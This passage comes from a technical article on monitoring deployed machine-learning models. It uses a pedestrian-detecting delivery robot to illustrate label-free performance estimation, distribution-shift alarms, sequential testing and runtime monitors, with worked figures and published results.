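Participants also complained that they had too few high-quality correct answers to check outputs against. People can't review outputs as fast as new users arrive, and one participant asked how to combine human labelling with a language model that acts as judge. Prediction-powered inference is one way to do this, but it still requires people to label a random sample. Automated user surveys are a poor substitute for this labelling, because only unhappy users tend to answer them.

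Other obstacles are mostly organizational or financial. Participants said companies often lacked a performance baseline, or a threshold at which a decline should trigger a review. Some failures become visible only after long tracking, which costs money, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. One participant described waiting months for approval of a field study. The delivery company could remove some of these obstacles before its first robot goes out by recording the test result as a baseline, deciding what miss rate would make it withdraw the detector, and including the auditors' wages in the price of a delivery.

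## Estimating performance when no correct answers are available

An audit isn't possible while labels are late or missing. A lender, for example, has to wait to see who repays, and a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a customer's report (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Data can also change faster than people can label them (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Evaluate*).

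Suppose a privacy complaint in autumn stops the delivery company's auditors from watching video for a month. The robots still record the weather, the light and the detector's outputs. The company also has 20,000 labelled encounters from spring, including 27 misses. It can try to estimate the current miss rate by reweighting the spring results, using the detector's confidence, or comparing the detector with other models.

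### Reweighting old labelled data

*Importance weighting* counts each old labelled case more heavily if such cases have become more common, and less heavily if they have become rarer. For a case with recorded features *x*, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = (share of such cases now) / (share of such cases in the old data)

and the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*L*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ is 1 if the model failed on old case *i* and 0 if it didn't. The weight is the first factor in the formula that Ulichney and Coston use to carry results from one hospital to another.

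The company needs the new shares, which it can get from its weather log and the detector's reports. The reports leave out the people whom the detector missed, but these are too few to alter the shares much. In the autumn mix from earlier, the calculation is:

| Situation | Old share | New share | Weight | Misses in spring | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 7 | 5 |
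| Dry night | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 10 | 12 |
| Rainy night | 5% | 20% | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 27 | 57 |

The estimate is 57/20,000, or 0.285%. This is the true rate in the new mix if the detector does as well in each situation as it did in spring.

The estimate has a standard error of about 0.067 percentage points. This is less precise than you would expect from 20,000 labels, because 40 of the 57 weighted misses come from only ten real ones. If the company could label encounters in the new mix, it would need only about 6,400 of them for the same precision.

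The company can find the weights for three situations by division, but with dozens of features, most combinations occur rarely or never. Engineers therefore often train a second model to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its output, though these weights can be badly wrong. If the model is trained on equal numbers of both and estimates an 80% chance that a case is new, the weight for that case is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

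*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the full ratio. It weights the old data as equally as possible while making selected averages match those of the new data. In practice, it divides each feature and the model's output into ten ranges and matches the share of cases in each range. Matching too few averages can fail completely. For example, if the old values are split evenly between −1 and 1, and the new values between −2 and 2, both averages are zero, so matching them leaves the weights equal even though the two sets share no values. Amoukou and colleagues report that the method estimates error 30% to 70% better than earlier methods. They developed it for tables of records, not images.

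No weighting can make up for a kind of case, such as an encounter in snow, that is absent from the old data.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability and chooses the answer with the highest one, which is its *confidence*. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The average confidence of such a model on unlabelled data is an estimate of its accuracy there:

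estimated accuracy = (1/*m*) Σ *q*ᵢ

where *m* is the number of new cases and *q*ᵢ is the confidence on case *i*.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers usually adjust the confidence first. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores *z* by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities:

*p*ⱼ = e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ₖ/*T*)

A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The engineers choose the *T* at which average confidence equals accuracy on old labelled data, then use the same *T* on the new data.

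*Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), which *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced, counts confident cases instead of averaging the confidence:

1. Measure the accuracy on labelled data. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases.
2. Find the threshold *t* that the same number of cases exceed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.70.
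3. On the new data, take the share of cases above *t* as the estimated accuracy. If 820 of 1,000 new cases are above 0.70, the estimate is 82%.

Some of the 900 cases above the threshold are wrong, and exactly as many below it are right, so the two errors cancel. ATC assumes that they will also cancel in the new data. Pham and colleagues point out that users must fit the threshold again for every new model, so the company could not reuse version 12's threshold for version 13.

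### Estimates from disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. So the company could train a second detector on the same pictures, with a different random starting point, and use the share of new images on which the two disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This needs no labels, but it misses every case where both models give the same wrong answer.

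Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use disagreement without assuming that it equals the error rate. They compared many neural networks on old and new data, and found that when accuracy on the new data followed a straight line against accuracy on the old data, agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. Nobody can draw the accuracy line without new labels, but anyone can draw the agreement line. Their simpler method works as follows:

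1. Collect several networks for the same task, and measure each one's accuracy on old labelled data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the new data.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + *b*. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
4. Put each network's old accuracy into the same line to predict its new accuracy.

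On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog added, the agreement line had *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on the clear photographs, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. Baek and colleagues compared it with several other methods, and the average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, included these:

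| New data | Agreement line, refined | ATC | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with added fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife camera images | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The agreement line did worse on the last two rows, but users could have anticipated this without labels by checking how well the line fit. It accounted for 99.6% of the variation in agreement in fog but only 23% for the cancer images, and such a poor fit is a sign not to trust the prediction. None of the other methods in the comparison has such a check.

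The comparison used at least 50 networks for each shift, and few companies have that many. Baek and colleagues also tried comparing copies of a single network saved at intervals during its training. The average error was 2.2 points on one new set of photographs and 3.6 on another, so a company with one model can use the method, though the estimates are somewhat less precise. The match between the two lines has been observed, but they don't claim that it always holds. It failed for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

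These errors are small for a classifier that is right 85% of the time, but large for the delivery company's detector. The smallest average error for any dataset in the comparison was 0.27 percentage points, twice the detector's miss rate in spring.

### Calibrating each class separately

The company also needs the detector's miss rate rather than its overall accuracy, because if most images contain no pedestrian, it could miss every pedestrian and still be right about most images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool called MOVAL.

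A single temperature can make average confidence match overall accuracy while leaving the model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL therefore fits a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted class. It also uses confidence scores other than the highest probability, such as one that measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. The final version, the MOVAL Ensemble, averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimators.

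With a calibrated probability for each class, a user can estimate *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the model finds:

estimated sensitivity = (sum of *p*ᵢ over cases that the model reports) / (sum of *p*ᵢ over all cases)

Suppose the robots record 100,000 clips a day, with at most one pedestrian in each. The detector reports a pedestrian in 20,000 clips, with an average probability of 99.9%, so about 19,980 of them should contain one. In the other 80,000 clips, the average probability of a pedestrian is 0.034%, so the detector should miss about 27. The estimated miss rate is 27/20,007, or 0.135%. But if the correct average for those 80,000 clips is 0.068%, there are about 54 misses and the rate is 0.27%. A difference of 0.034 percentage points in the average probability doubles the estimated miss rate, and the company would need tens of thousands of labelled clips to detect an error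 that small.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Two tasks used small photographs with artificial damage, one used images of skin lesions, and three involved *segmentation*, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ or lesion in a scan. They report that MOVAL cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by over half in segmentation. The 43% figure seems to refer to skin lesions, where the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.9 points, compared with 6.9 for ATC with ordinary temperature scaling. Across all three classification tasks, the error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

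Some errors remained very large:

| What the MOVAL Ensemble estimated | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on skin lesions from seven other collections | 3.9 |
| F1-score on heart scans from other sites | 2.6 |
| F1-score on brain lesions, artificially altered scans | 2.1 |
| F1-score on brain lesions, scans from 12 other scanners | 25.5 |
| Sensitivity, average of the classification tasks | 15.8 |
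| Precision, average of the classification tasks | 24.1 |

*Precision* is the share of the model's reports that are correct, and the F1-score combines it with sensitivity. The two rows for brain lesions are the most informative, because an engineer who had tried MOVAL only on altered scans would have expected errors of about two points, then found errors 12 times as large on scans from other scanners. The delivery company cares most about sensitivity, and an average error of 15.8 points would make the estimate useless.

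Li and colleagues also picked a different combination of estimators for each task and measure, so a user with a new task may not get the same improvement. They designed MOVAL for changes in how a hospital takes images, such as a new scanner, and advise users to make sure the kinds of patients and the labelling rules stay the same.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method based on *optimal transport*, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The transport method uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference. It was less sensitive to changing conditions than average confidence, and most of its errors stayed below ten percentage points. Errors of that size may be small enough to notice a collapse in performance, but they are still far too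 large for the robots.

### When the records are wrong too

A recording fault can also change the data. Suppose that half of the robots' rain sensors break in autumn and log rainy nights as dry ones. The log then shows 50% dry days, 40% dry nights and 10% rainy nights. Reweighting with these incorrect shares gives 0.205% instead of 0.285%, even though the calculation itself is correct.

Leest and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one scenario, users really become less active. In another, a failed link between two database tables sets the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, although their behaviour hasn't changed. A third combines both. They estimated the model's F1-score with importance weighting, with optimal transport, and by assuming that nothing had changed. Here optimal transport pairs each new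 record with an old labelled one and keeps the old label, as if the new record were a distorted copy. The average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Recording fault | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well for the kind of change it assumes and badly for the other. When both kinds occurred together, ignoring the new data would have worked better than using either method. Leest and colleagues offer this result, from one model and one dataset, as an illustration, but the reason for it is general. Inactive users and users with missing records look the same in the data, but only the inactive users are more likely to leave.

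They use the data pipeline's logs to find the recording faults, reproduce those faults in the old labelled data, and then correct for the change in users. In their experiments with simulated faults, handling the faults and the change in users separately generally improved the estimates. The method requires a company to know which of its records are faulty. The delivery company could find out by comparing its rain sensors with a weather station.

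### Why no method works for every shift

Every estimate in this section uses old labelled data, new inputs and the outputs of one or more models. All of these can be identical in two situations where the right answers differ. For example, the city's scooter rule raised the miss rate from 0.135% to about 0.63% without changing the images, the detector's confidence or its disagreements with other models.

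Let *a* and *b* be the two true rates, and let *g* be the estimate that some method produces. The method receives the same data in both cases, so *g* is the same, and

|*g* − *a*| + |*g* − *b*| ≥ |*a* − *b*|

At least one of the two errors is therefore at least half the difference (about 0.25 percentage points here). A method that makes random choices has the same limit, because its results have the same distribution in both cases. More video doesn't help, because it only shows more precisely what the streets look like.

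*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models that return a set of possible answers instead of one. It also explains that the result is compatible with methods that have guarantees, because those methods assume some link between the old and new data, such as covariate shift, which rules out one of the two situations before anyone collects a label. Li and colleagues likewise caution against expecting a guarantee for MOVAL under arbitrary shifts.

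The methods differ in the link they assume:

| Method | What has to hold | How it could fail for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The miss rate for given recorded features is unchanged, and the old data include every kind of new case | People start carrying something that hides them from the camera |
| Average confidence and ATC | Confidence has the same relation to correctness as in the old data | The detector confidently takes a person for a rubbish bin |
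| Disagreement | Disagreement has a known relation to error, which shared mistakes don't upset | Two detectors trained on similar pictures take the same person for a bin |

Suppose that a shop in the city starts selling long, dark umbrellas that hide a person down to the knees, and that they raise the rainy-night miss rate from 1% to 4%. The true miss rate in the autumn mix is now

0.50 × 0.05% + 0.30 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 4% = 0.885%

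or 177 misses a day. The weather log is the same as before, so importance weighting still gives 0.285%, or 57 misses a day. Adding "long umbrella" to the recorded features wouldn't repair the estimate, since the spring data contain no such umbrellas to reweight.

The other methods might do better. Average confidence will fall if the detector is less confident on images with umbrellas, and disagreement will rise if the umbrellas cause two detectors to make different errors. But if both detectors classify the dark shape as a bin with high confidence, neither method will reveal the error, and the company can't tell from unlabelled images which of these is happening.

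### Using an estimate and checking it

An estimate made without current labels is most useful while people are waiting for labels or deciding what to label first. Even from the wrong figure of 0.285%, the company could have seen that it no longer met its claim of "below 0.2%", which was reason enough to slow the robots down on rainy nights before anyone watched a clip. The company should not use such an estimate as evidence that it does meet the claim. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labelling if the estimate falls below the acceptable level, if different confidence scores give very different estimates, or if the estimated mix of classes differs greatly from the mix in the labelled data.

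A small audit can check the assumption behind the estimate. The company should audit rainy nights, where a failure of that assumption would matter most, because they account for 40 of the 57 weighted misses. The privacy authority might let auditors watch clips of 300 randomly chosen rainy-night encounters with the faces blurred, which would take 50 minutes at ten seconds per clip. If the miss rate there is still 1%, the auditors should find about three misses, and if it is 4%, about 12. If the company decides beforehand to reject the estimate at seven or more misses, it has a 3% chance of rejecting it when the rate is still 1% and a 96% chance when the rate is 4%.

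The company would learn very little by spreading the same 300 checks over all encounters, because it should expect about one miss if its estimate is right and about three if the umbrellas have appeared. Even with all 300 checks on rainy nights, the audit is too small to reliably detect a modest change. If the rainy-night miss rate had risen to 1.5%, the auditors would find four or five misses on average, and the company would usually keep its estimate.

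If they do find 12, the company can put the new rate into the calculation. The 95% interval for the rainy-night miss rate is then about 2% to 7%. If the other two rates are unchanged, the overall miss rate is between about 0.5% and 1.5%.

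## Detecting that operating conditions have changed

The company ordered that small audit because its weather log had already led it to suspect a change. Many changes come without such a warning, so the company also needs an alarm that runs every day.

An alarm can mean that the inputs have changed, that the failure rate has risen, or that the failure rate has passed a limit fixed in advance. Any of these can happen without all the others. The detector's usual miss rate is 0.135%, and the company's claim sets a limit of 0.2%:

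| What happens | New miss rate | Inputs changed? | Miss rate up? | Above 0.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month without rain | 0.095% | Yes | No | No |
| A month with 7% rainy nights instead of 5% | 0.154% | Yes | Yes | No |
| The autumn mix | 0.285% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city's scooter rule | 0.63% | No | Yes | Yes |

Unlabelled images are enough to test whether the inputs have changed, but the company needs labels, or an assumption that replaces them, to find out whether misses have become more common. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful if it raises the expected loss by more than a user-chosen tolerance. They argue that other shifts should not trigger an alarm, because needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run.

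### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A *two-sample test* checks whether two collections of data could plausibly come from the same source. The company could compare this month's images with last month's as follows:

1. Summarise each image in a few numbers, such as its average brightness or the detector's *internal features*, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer.
2. Measure the distance between the two months, for example the difference between their averages.
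3. Shuffle all the images together, split them at random into two groups, and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times.
4. Report a change at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one.

The method needs no labels, which are not usually available when a detector has to decide, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes. But the more data it has, the smaller the differences it reports. Suppose dry nights rise from 25% to 25.5% of encounters and dry days fall by the same amount, so that the robots miss about one more person a week. With 600,000 encounters in each month, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08 percentage points. The half-point rise is more than six standard errors, so the test will almost certainly report a change.

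The size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does, so ignoring small changes doesn't solve the problem. Leest and colleagues point out that a fault emptying a whole group of database columns may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other column may badly damage it. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways, including blurring them, drawing zigzags over them and moving the digit within the frame. Moving the digit looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only change that consistently harmed the network.

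### Why a daily test soon raises a false alarm

Suppose the company runs an independent test at the 5% level on each day's images. If nothing changes for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

and over a year a false alarm is practically certain. If the company instead tests all the data since launch every evening, the tests overlap and false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes this as a trap for anyone who applies a test designed for a fixed sample to an endless stream.

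The company could make each test stricter. For 30 days of monitoring, it could divide the 5% by 30 and test each day at the 0.17% level. With no end date, it needs daily levels that add up to 5% over an infinite number of days, such as 0.05 × 6/(π²*i*²) on day *i*. By day 100 the level is about 0.0003%, so only a very large change would trigger the alarm.

Many companies apparently don't correct for repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines systems in which a language model grades another model's answers, and calls a rolling z-test, which repeatedly tests a recent average, the industry default. When nothing had changed, this test raised false alarms 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test on the same observations raised them 3% of the time and still detected each real change in at least 83% of runs.

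### A running evidence value

A *sequential test* of this kind keeps a single number, the evidence value, which starts at 1. After each checked encounter, the company multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 as long as the miss rate is within the limit. For a limit of 0.2%, the factor could be

- 0.003/0.002 = 1.5 after a miss
- 0.997/0.998 ≈ 0.999 after a success

This is a bet that the true miss rate is 0.3%. If the rate is exactly 0.2%, the average factor is 0.002 × 1.5 + 0.998 × (0.997/0.998) = 1. If the rate is lower, the average factor is below 1.

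The evidence value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are fair at best. Suppose she stops as soon as she has £20. On average she can't finish with more than she started with, so her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. In general,

P(evidence value ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

which mathematicians call Ville's inequality. The bound covers the whole future, so the company can look at the value as often as it likes. If it raises an alarm at 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%.

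Here is how the value might develop in the autumn mix, with auditors checking 2,000 random encounters a day:

| Day | Misses found | Day's factor | Evidence value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.48 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.32 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.46 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.48 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.54 | 21.4 |

The alarm goes off on day 8. On average it would take about ten days at the autumn miss rate of 0.285%.

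This bet is poor at detecting small violations. The evidence value tends to grow only when the miss rate is above about 0.25%, so at 0.22% it tends to shrink. The company can run several bets side by side, for instance on 0.22%, 0.3% and 1%, and use the average of their evidence values, which obeys the same bound. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) uses this kind of betting to test whether a model's risk has passed a limit fixed in advance.

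The bound holds only if the average factor is at most 1 given everything seen so far, and clustered failures can break this condition. If one robot with a dirty lens accounts for seven of the ten misses in a day's audit, those ten misses still multiply the evidence by nearly eight. Pan and colleagues warn about such dependence in data streams, and its effects can be severe. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through detectors with a formal limit on false alarms, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting how often a detector goes off on clean data before trusting its guarantee. The delivery company could do this with its spring records.

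### Monitoring with labels

The company may want to know whether the detector has become worse than it was before release, but it doesn't know the earlier miss rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by calculating an upper bound *U* on the earlier rate from labelled test data. As labels arrive from live use, they calculate a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average failure rate since launch, using a method that keeps the bound valid at all times. They raise an alarm when

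*L*ₜ > *U* + tolerance

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee still holds if the mix of inputs keeps changing and the labels arrive late, though late labels also delay the alarm.

When failures are rare, the choice of bound strongly affects how soon a change is detected. With 20,000 test encounters, a simple bound called Hoeffding's inequality would put *U* about 0.96 percentage points above the observed miss rate of 0.135%, so only a very large increase in the miss rate would trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that account for the variance in the data are much tighter and lead to earlier detection.

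In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on how each new error ranks among earlier ones. For each new labelled case, they calculate *p*, the share of cases with a larger error. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but small values become more common if the model gets worse. One of their bets multiplies the evidence by 1.5 − *p*, which is 1.4 when *p* = 0.1 and 0.6 when *p* = 0.9.

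They compared this approach with a betting version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on three sets of records, after changing the relation between inputs and right answers. Both methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%. The average delays over 200 runs, counted in labelled cases after the change, were:

| Data | Prinster and colleagues | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 |
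| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The two tests detect slightly different things, which may explain part of the gap. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test responded only when the right answer fell outside the model's predicted range more often, whereas the ranking test can respond to any change in the pattern of errors, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues reduce alarms about harmless changes by reweighting the old cases to match the new inputs. In one experiment on the medical data, the inputs changed but the predicted ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. Only the unweighted test raised an alarm.

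### Monitoring with few labels or none

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects automatic labels with a few human ones, can also speed up an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, put its estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In their experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step:

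| Task | Failure rate passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model facing harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

Using the unlabelled data cut the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. The alarm on the language model came earlier when the automatic labeller was more accurate, at about step 450 on average with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest labeller. The standard setting allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, much looser than the company's 5%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. In a separate check on the language model with a 15% limit, the false-alarm rate stayed below 15%.

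*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect harmful changes when new data has no labels. The method trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, and uses old labelled data to choose a threshold of predicted error above which most cases really do have large errors. It then raises an alarm if the share of new cases above the threshold rises significantly. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually ranks cases with large errors above those with small ones.

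They tested the method on US census records with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a model for each state on data from 2014, then applied it to other states and to years up to 2018. In each test, the change began after 3,300 cases. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

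The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases with a high predicted error but a low true error don't become more common. For the robots, this assumption could fail at Halloween if the second model predicts errors on costumes that the detector handles well. The method can also miss a harmful change, for example when neither model recognises a person under a long umbrella.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to models that adjust themselves during use, but uses the model's own uncertainty instead of predicted errors. When Zhang and colleagues ran this method on the noisy photographs, it raised no alarm during the experiment. This suggests that even one label per step is very useful.

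### Delay, slow drift and small groups

A stricter limit on false alarms delays real alarms. If the company waits for an evidence value of 100 instead of 20, the false-alarm bound falls from 5% to 1%, but the average delay in the autumn mix rises from about 10 days to 15. The robots miss 30 more people a day in autumn than in spring, so the extra five days mean 150 more misses. In a benchmark in *What Changed?* (2026), a sequential test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. The paper also compares detectors after adjusting each one to raise no false alarms on unchanged data. This is fairer than using default settings, because a detector that goes off constantly will seem fast.

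The delay depends even more on the size of the change. The umbrellas in the autumn mix raised the miss rate to 0.885%, which would usually trigger the alarm on the first day. A rise to 0.22% would take about five months to detect, even with a bet on exactly that rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) likewise finds a longer expected delay for smaller increases in loss.

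A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm. Suppose the detector runs for 30 days at 0.135% before the autumn mix arrives. By then the evidence value has typically shrunk to about a trillionth, and it will take more than three months to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has a milder form of this problem because it uses the average since launch. Even without estimation error, that average would not pass 0.2% until 23 days after the change. With a slow drift, the good early results hide the rise for even longer.

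One remedy is to start a new test every morning and raise an alarm when any of the running tests reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 365, the first false alarm would come after at least a year on average, and the company would detect the autumn mix in two to three weeks. The guarantee is weaker, because it no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. For a company that expects to run robots for years, that seems a reasonable tradeoff to avoid a three-month wait.

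Changes that affect only a small group are harder to find in an overall average. Farran's monitor, which tracks how well a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, took much longer to detect changes confined to part of the inputs. Suppose the umbrellas appear during the spring weather mix. The miss rate on rainy nights rises from 1% to 4%, but rainy nights account for only 5% of encounters, so the overall rate rises to 0.285% and the overall test takes about ten days. The company could instead test each of the three situations separately, with a limit of 1.5% for rainy nights. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, each test has to reach 60 instead of 20. The rainy-night test would still detect the change in about five days, from only 100 checks a night. This works only if the company has chosen the right groups beforehand.

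Only a test that uses labels can detect a change, such as the scooter rule, that leaves the inputs looking the same. It would typically detect the change in about a day if the auditors have the new labelling guide. Prinster and colleagues run a test on inputs alongside their main one to help find the cause of an alarm. If only the main test goes off, they conclude that the right answers have changed rather than the inputs.

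### How many labels it takes to decide on a change

After an alarm, the company may consider a new version of the detector or let the current one adjust itself to the new images, but either step could make things worse. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of such an adjustment with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The adjustment recalculated some of the network's internal averages from each new batch of images and combined the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when the batches contained a mixture of classes, but when the images arrived one class at a time, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network.

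Their system, PORTAL, uses a few fresh labels to choose between the original and adjusted networks for each batch, and reached 51.3% on the same images. It records every candidate's predictions before it requests a label, so one label is enough to score all of them. Only cases on which the candidates disagree help it choose. It stops when the remaining labels could no longer change the choice, or when another label would cost more than it could gain. With two candidates, the expected gain in accuracy from any number of further labels is at most

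(√(*d*² + *s*²) − *d*)/2

where *d* is the leader's estimated advantage and *s* is the uncertainty about it. If the leader is ahead by three percentage points with an uncertainty of four, the most that further labels can gain on average is (5 − 3)/2 = 1 point.

The delivery company can use the same idea to compare versions 12 and 13. If the versions disagree about 40 of a day's 20,000 encounters, the company only needs to label those 40 to find out which version missed fewer people that day. Those labels won't identify people whom both versions missed, so the company still needs a random audit to estimate either version's miss rate.

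Labels are most valuable when adjusting the network could do serious harm. On another set of images, always using the adjusted network lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and checking a few labels first reduced the loss to 0.35 points. Labels didn't help where the adjustment was reliably good. On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, always using the adjusted network gave 79.7% accuracy without any labels, while PORTAL used about 612 labels and reached 79.3%.

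If the choice of what to label is biased, more labels can increase confidence in the wrong candidate. For example, if the auditors labelled only clips from rainy nights, each new batch of labels would make the company more certain that it should switch to version 13, which is slightly worse overall. Old labels can also mislead the company. PORTAL reuses them to save money, which assumes that the relation between the candidates' predictions and the right answers hasn't changed. An alarm is a reason to doubt this assumption, so the company should compare the two versions on clips recorded since the change.

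## Checking individual predictions while the system runs

Audits and alarms use many encounters to estimate a rate or detect a change in it. But when the detector finds no pedestrian in an image, a robot approaching a crossing has a fraction of a second to decide whether to rely on that single prediction.

The miss rate is of little help here. Suppose the company considers a missed pedestrian 50 times as bad as a needless stop, since most misses end harmlessly. If *q* is the probability that the detector has missed somebody, stopping is the better choice when

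50*q* > 1 − *q*

or when *q* is above about 2%. The overall miss rate is 0.135%, and even on rainy nights it is only 1%, so a robot that knew only these rates would never stop unless the detector reported someone. But if there is a large raindrop in the middle of the lens, *q* might be 30%.

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks a model's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can trigger a response, such as slowing down. It has to separate risky predictions from safe ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. If a model misses in 0.135% of encounters, a score that gave every encounter a 0.135% chance of a miss would be calibrated but useless for deciding when to stop.

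### How the main kinds of monitor work

The simplest monitor rejects a prediction if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Others measure uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their answers, or by running one network several times with parts switched off at random. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, report that studies have repeatedly found that groups of networks give good uncertainty estimates. They also warn that a single network is often confident and wrong on data unlike its training data.

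Confidence scores are especially hard to use with a pedestrian detector, because it usually gives them only to the objects it reports. If it reports nobody, there is no low-scoring report to reject. *TRIM* (2026) describes such misses as silent, since the software that plans the vehicle's path gets no sign that anything is missing. The company could also examine weak candidates that the detector discarded, but some missed people won't produce even those.

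A second kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple one for a model that finds runways in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. It measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training pictures. They also built a separate monitor that uses the aircraft's position and angle to check whether it is inside the operational design domain.

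Monitors can also check a network's internal features, also called activations. Dario and colleagues used a method that works like this:

1. Run the network on its training pictures and save the activations behind each correct detection.
2. Sort similar activations into groups, and record the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. These ranges form a "box".
3. During operation, flag any detection whose activations lie outside all the boxes.

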